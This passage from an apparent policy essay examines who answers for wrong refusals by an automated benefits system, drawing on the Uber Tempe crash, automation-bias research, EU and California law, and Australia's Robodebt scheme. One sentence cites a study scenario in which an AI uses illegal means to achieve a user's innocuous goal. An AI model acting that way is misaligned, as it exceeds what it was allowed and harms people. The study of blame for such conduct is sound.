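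The office could keep the model for ordinary wages and withdraw it only from the 300 refusals a week that involve a sharp change in pay, where most of the errors are. Whole-case officers would need about 96 hours a week to decide those claims, the equivalent of just over three full-time posts. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback to manual work and on how long it can last while developers repair the system. An office without such a plan will be tempted to accept almost any test result because it can't manage without the system.

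## Deciding who answers, before and after a failure

Even if the benefits office withdraws the model from claims with a sharp change in pay, some wrong refusals will go out. A reviewer will miss a rent figure from an old lease, and a man will ring to ask why he has lost his housing support. The office can decide beforehand who owes him an explanation and who has to answer for the mistake. Otherwise people will argue over this after the failure, when everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

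### Four views of who should answer

Many rules assume that a named person should answer for each decision. The European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) gives the example of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which says of high-impact federal decisions that "the final decision must be made by a human". If the letter named its reviewer, the man would have somebody to ask, and she might read more carefully. She could tell him that the office recorded an income of £2,400, but not why the program misread his payslip. The letter still wouldn't name the manager who chose the threshold.

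In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for a decision before adopting it. He surveyed about 40 oversight policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people can't. He thinks such policies create a false sense of security and help vendors and agencies avoid accountability. The agency would also have to provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it planned, and it could adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval.

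Green's rule would have made the office plant its errors before it sent any letters. A detection rate of 40 per cent would have been hard to defend in public, so the man might never have received his refusal. However, the proposal applies mainly before any particular claim exists. It doesn't settle who rings the man back when an approved system fails, and it depends on the agency telling the approving body the truth.

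A third view is that responsibility should be proportional to control. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to assign responsibility according to how effective different human-in-the-loop arrangements are, so that people don't become scapegoats for failures they couldn't control. Under this view, the letter clerk would bear very little responsibility.

Control is hard to measure. By Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, almost all of the responsibility fell on the reviewer, although the payslip was in another program. A fair measure would have to include what she could reasonably find out. Even if responsibility were divided fairly, with 50 per cent for the supplier and 30 for the manager, say, the man would still need one person who could tell him what happened.

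Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, argues that human oversight fails at two things policymakers expect of it, improving performance and preserving human agency. They also expect it to locate responsibility, but he argues that it places responsibility on people improperly. He objects to treating oversight as one thing, and distinguishes the overseer as "final decision-maker", "system operator" and "supply chain input". The benefits office seems to have all three. The reviewer confirms refusals, the team leader can stop the system, and the correction clerk supplies the model with data. Goldenfein argues that managers use such roles to balance compliance, efficiency and liability.

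He goes too far in saying that studies consistently find no improvement in performance, since the call workers in Allegheny County and the recruiters in Denmark both seem to have improved on their systems. But he is right to ask what a particular overseer is for. If the office mainly wants the reviewer's name on the letter so it can blame her, better training won't fix her job.

In the case of the refusal letter, both the office and its employees should be accountable. As an institution, the office should justify the system before using it and be responsible to the man for a correct decision. Employees should answer within the office for what they could see and change, and one of them should be assigned to explain the result to the man.

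### The driver at Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found many problems at Uber. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. To avoid false alarms, they had also made the software wait a second before emergency braking, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

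Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded whether operators were watching the road, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB listed the company's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

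Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system and the organisation behind it.

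Vasquez is an awkward example of the crumple zone, because Elish had in mind people with limited control. The bankers who had to explain refusals they couldn't change are closer to the idea. Vasquez had working brakes and a working steering wheel, and she knew that her job was to watch the road, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible for looking at her phone. But Uber had given one person a monotonous job that people predictably do badly, removed her colleague and seldom checked how she was doing. Her case fits the crumple zone in that she was the only one to face criminal charges.

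A similar inquiry at the benefits office would ask whether the reviewer opened the payslip. It should also ask who decided that 7.2 minutes was enough, and whether anyone checked how reviewers were working before a claimant lost his home.

### When following the machine is negligent

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two ways people come to follow a machine's mistaken output. In weak automation bias, people don't consult accessible evidence that contradicts the output, which resembles negligence because they should have looked. In strong automation bias, they consider the evidence and follow the output anyway, a form of deference that gives the machine's judgement more weight than its record justifies.

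They illustrate strong bias with a loan officer who thinks a customer with irregular income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. A scoring system rates the customer high-risk. The officer knows the system's training data contained too few people with such incomes, but he follows the rating because the system has usually been right. His lack of confidence doesn't excuse him, since he had a specific reason to doubt this rating.

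Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be rational, especially where people couldn't check the output in a reasonable time. They criticise people who have evidence that a particular output is wrong and still follow it. This distinction seems right, but it is difficult to apply afterwards. Once everyone knows that the £2,400 was back pay, the payslip looks like much stronger evidence than it may have seemed at the time.

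Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the right expertise could, with reasonable effort, recognise it as contradictory. Evidence that is technically available but takes an unreasonable amount of work to reach doesn't count. They also place errors that result from an unreasonable workload outside automation bias.

By this test, the reviewer is often not negligent, because she has time to fully check only 150 of her 250 weekly refusals. The manager knows this and is the person to question about the other 100.

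The reviewer isn't automatically excused, though. If the handoff note told her that nobody had compared the income with the payslip, and she could have opened the payslip in seconds through a link, she should have looked. If she did look, worked out that the payment covered three months and confirmed the refusal anyway because she trusted the model, that is strong automation bias. If she confirmed it because her team leader punishes overrides, she may still share the blame, but the cause is her fear of him. Jovchevski and colleagues give a similar example of doctors who feel pressure to follow a prescribing system because they could lose their licence for departing from it.

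### Whom the public blames

People who hear about a failure may not make these distinctions. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two online experiments in which 780 participants read about an AI triage system that misclassified a hospital patient, who then died. Participants then rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

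In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse either had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. The ratings were almost the same whether she had to authorise decisions or could only intervene. Removing her control altogether substantially changed the ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board, and the nurse's ratings changed the most.

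The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied the quality of the design. In the good version, the system responded to the reasons the people in charge would consider decisive, and its behaviour could be traced to somebody who understood it. A poor design raised the ratings for the IT staff and the board but left the nurse's almost unchanged. The researchers call the increase pronounced, although the design explained only about 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in those ratings. Evidence that a system was badly designed may therefore lead people to hold others responsible as well as the operator, rather than instead of the operator.

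Controls that don't work may make this worse. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, reports four experiments in which people assigned more responsibility to someone who could in theory have taken control, even if that person had neither the time nor the ability to do so. So a "return" button that does nothing could make the reviewer look guiltier to the public as well as to herself.

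Working with an AI can also raise the share of blame that falls on a person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people across four studies to judge mistakes in bank lending. Participants rated a person as more responsible when their partner was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. This happened even when participants imagined themselves in the job. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see AI as less autonomous. The studies used imagined scenarios, and the researchers did not register their analyses in advance.

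In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed an AI more than the person using it when the person set an innocuous goal and the AI used illegal means to achieve it. Perceived autonomy could explain both this result and the lending result, since this AI chose its own means, whereas a lending model only assists with a decision.

This gives the office a reason to write down each person's duties before anything goes wrong, though it doesn't settle who deserves blame. Without that record, a journalist or minister may immediately blame the person named on the letter.

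### What the law requires

A human review can satisfy a legal requirement, keep a decision outside a rule on automation, or both. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, describes both roles under the UK's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The table covers EU law, as if the benefits office were in the EU, and one American law.

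| Rule | What it asks for | What protects the worker | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them | Working controls | 2 December 2027 for benefit decisions |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Employers using high-risk systems must give overseers competence, training, authority and support | A claim to that support, but no express protection for overriding | 2 December 2027 for benefit decisions |
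| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, apart from limited exceptions | Covers workers when such a decision is about them | Since May 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Labour platforms must staff human oversight and review contested decisions | Overseers can't lose their jobs or face discipline for doing this work | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
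| California's SB 947 | A person must corroborate discipline or dismissal that relies primarily on an automated output | Notice, a contact and a description of the data on request | 1 July 2027 |

Of these, Article 26 matters most to the benefits office. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page also requires an organisation to monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The organisation must tell people affected by such decisions that it used the system. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system on them at work.

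These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. It also softened a separate duty, so organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use before the new rules apply, unless the design changes significantly in the meantime (Council of the EU, 2026). An existing benefits model could therefore run for almost four more years before Article 26 binds the office.

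The Act also divides responsibility for automation bias oddly. Article 14 requires the supplier to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the bias occurs at the organisation using the system, which controls much of the context that causes it. They add that it is hard to prove bias influenced a decision when nobody can establish the right answer. A supplier could display a warning on every screen while the office kept the 7.2-minute target, and a regulator would struggle to show what effect either had.

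GDPR Article 22 protects the claimant more directly. European data protection authorities expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, so the office can't avoid Article 22 just by having a reviewer click to confirm each refusal. If one of the exceptions allows full automation, the claimant still needs safeguards. For the contract and consent exceptions, these include the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

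The SCHUFA judgment closed a related gap. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have avoided explaining the score by saying that the lender had made the decision, and the lender couldn't have explained it. The ruling was about two separate organisations, but if courts applied the same reasoning within one, having a reviewer who routinely confirmed the model's refusals would do little to keep the organisation outside Article 22.

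The Platform Work Directive protects overseers best. Platforms must give them authority to override automated decisions and must not punish them for using it. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review of such decisions, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. These rules bind only digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing companies, but any employer could adopt its own policy against punishing overseers who override automated decisions.

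California's law protects workers who are the subject of a decision. If the benefits office were in California and wanted to dismiss a reviewer mainly because software scored her as slow, a person would first have to corroborate the score with the underlying data or other evidence. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, the employer can't use the score if the person checking it finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law covers public employers too, but it doesn't define "primarily relies", so employers will probably dispute when it applies. It wouldn't help a reviewer whose team leader used no software in deciding to discipline her for too many overrides.

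### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation and no machine learning. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared people's benefit records with the annual income recorded by the tax office. If the two seemed not to match and the person didn't explain why, the department spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging made her income look like A$1,000 a fortnight all year, even when she had no job, so she appeared to owe money.

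The law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, so these averages could not establish a debt. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It traced how warnings had failed to stop the scheme.

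| Who | What they knew | Could they stop it? | Where the warning ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, 2014 | Averaging didn't fit the law | No, they could only advise | The proposal to Cabinet said that no new law was needed |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services, 2015 | According to the Commission, that the proposal would mislead Cabinet | Yes | The Commission found that she stayed silent |
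| Scott Morrison, social services minister, 2015 | He had seen earlier advice that the law would have to change | Yes, he took the proposal to Cabinet | The Commission found that he didn't ask why the advice had changed |
| Colleen Taylor, compliance officer, 2017 | Staff were sending out debts that she believed were wrong | No | She wrote to Campbell, but the scheme continued |
| Terry Carney, tribunal member, 2017 | Averaging didn't prove a debt | Only in the cases before him | The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme |
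| An outside law firm, 2018 | Averaging was probably unlawful | No | The Department of Social Services left the advice in draft |

Campbell accepted that Cabinet had been misled but denied misleading it deliberately, and Morrison rejected the findings against him. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful.

The fact that nobody saw the whole only partly explains this failure. Taylor knew what was happening to individual claimants, lawyers knew what was wrong with the method, and a tribunal had said so in formal decisions. Each could produce a document, but somebody else had to act on it. The people with power over the scheme had promised savings from it, so they had reasons not to ask more questions.

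Green's institutional approval would not have been enough here either, at least if Cabinet had given it. Cabinet did approve the proposal, but the document it saw left out the decisive objection. Approval protects people only if the approvers also see the advice against the system.

The government repaid people and cancelled debts, paid A$112 million under the 2021 settlement, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Taxpayers bore those costs, and the consequences for individuals were much lighter. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. It could not penalise those who had left, and the others received sanctions such as reprimands, fines and demotions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people the inquiry had referred to it, then reversed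 that decision in February 2025.

At Tempe, the consequences fell on the person nearest the machine. In Robodebt, at least some reached senior officials, but only because a public inquiry could demand years of emails, drafts and briefings. A benefits office can't expect a Royal Commission into one refused claim, so it has to keep the evidence itself.

### Records that can reconstruct a case

The conditions for fair blame help to decide what to record. Somebody judging the refusal needs to know what each person contributed, what they could have known, and which other actions were realistically open to them. A record of the final click covers only a small part of this. The office should keep:

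- the original payslip, the figure the program took from it, and the versions of the program, model and threshold in use that day;
- what the reviewer's screen showed, including any handoff note, and whether she opened the payslip;
- the actions available to her, the number of cases in her queue and her target;
- her decision and the fact from the payslip on which she based it;
- earlier reports of the same fault, who received them, when, and what that person did;
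- who approved the system and later changes, with the test results and legal advice they saw, including unfinished advice;
- the letter, any phone call or appeal, and the date on which somebody corrected the mistake.

Suppose the records show that the reviewer opened the payslip for only three seconds, which on its own suggests carelessness. They also show that this was her sixty-first case of the day, against a target of 50, and that the service manager had received ten reports of misread back pay that month and answered none. The reviewer should still have to explain why she looked so briefly, but the manager's failure to answer the reports is more serious.

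Warnings need particular care, because those about Robodebt went no further than letters and drafts. Every report of a repeated fault should have a named recipient, a date for a reply and a written reason if the recipient decides to do nothing. The sender should see the reply. If it doesn't arrive in time, the report should go to the next person up, preferably someone whose performance isn't judged on clearing the backlog. Legal advice still in draft after a month should go to the head of the office.

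Software can record most of this automatically. Typing notes for an extra minute on each of the 2,000 weekly refusals would take reviewers 33 hours a week in total, so they should enter only the deciding fact and any reason for an override. The office should keep the records until the time for appeals and audits has passed. The AI Act's six-month minimum would be too short for a claimant who discovers a mistake after eight months.

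Detailed logs can also turn into surveillance. If a manager ranks reviewers by the seconds they spend on each payslip, reviewers will learn to leave payslips open while they do something else. The office should use individual logs to investigate cases and give private feedback, not to rank staff by speed, and it should let staff see the entries about themselves.

### An accountability table for the benefits office

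This table lists each duty with the information, authority and time that the person responsible needs to carry it out. The forum is whoever can question that person about it.

| Who | Answers for | Forum | Information | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction clerk | Fields she corrects | Team leader | Field and source document | Correct it or mark it unreadable | Two minutes a field |
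| Reviewer | Comparing income with the payslip | Team leader | Payslip beside the recorded figure | Hold or override | 7.5 minutes a case, ten more for an override |
| Irregular-income officer | Whole decision in the cases she takes | Service manager | Full file | Approve, refuse or ask for evidence | 19.2 minutes a case |
| Letter clerk | Name and address | Team leader | Draft, address and any hold | Correct or pause a letter | One minute a letter |
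| Phone agent | Explaining the refusal and passing on complaints | Team leader | Reason, payslip and deadline for appeal | Pause the refusal and escalate it | Ten minutes a call |
| Team leader | Fair questions and replies to escalated cases | Service manager | Case records, overrides and confirmations | Cut targets, stop refusals for a day | Ten hours a week |
| Service manager | Rate of wrong refusals, routing, threshold and unanswered warnings | Head of office | Test results, audits, appeals and repeated complaints | Change or suspend the model | One day a week |
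| Head of office | Using the system and staffing it | Elected council and external auditor | Test results and legal advice, including objections | Hire staff or withdraw the system | Half a day a month, and before any major change |
| Supplier | Known faults and repairs | Service manager, under the contract | Error reports with examples | Repair the program | Five working days to reply |

The times are invented, but the work has to fit within the reviewers' hours. Other officers take the 300 claims involving a sharp change in pay, which leaves the eight reviewers with 1,700 refusals a week. At 7.5 minutes each, these take 212.5 hours. Eighty overrides would take about 13 hours, practice cases eight hours, and answering the team leader's questions about 40 cases six hours. The total is just under the reviewers' 240 hours. Four irregular-income officers would have 120 hours, enough for their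 300 claims and about 75 that colleagues pass to them.

The office would therefore need to hire four people. Even then, the reviewers wouldn't have the 12 minutes a full check takes, so they answer only for the income. Nobody checks the rent again unless a field looks doubtful, and the service manager has to answer for that gap, for example by auditing a sample. If the head of the office wants reviewers to answer for the rent too, she has to pay for the extra time. At 12 minutes a case, the 1,700 refusals would take 127.5 more hours a week, or just over four more posts.

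A table like this could create new scapegoats, since it puts a name beside every kind of mistake. So the office needs a rule for days when reviewers lack the information or time to do their work. If the payslip doesn't load, or half the reviewers are ill and the queue doubles, the duty passes to whoever could have supplied what was missing or paused the work. A reviewer should report the problem if she can see it, but she shouldn't have to prove afterwards that she couldn't do two people's work.

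The man with the back payment would now have several chances to get a correct decision. The routing rule should send his claim to an irregular-income officer. If it doesn't, the reviewer has the payslip in front of her and time to read it. If she misses the back payment, the phone agent can see the figure when he rings, pause the refusal and pass the claim to an officer. The reviewer would have to explain to her team leader why she missed it, and the service manager would have to explain why the rule misrouted the claim.
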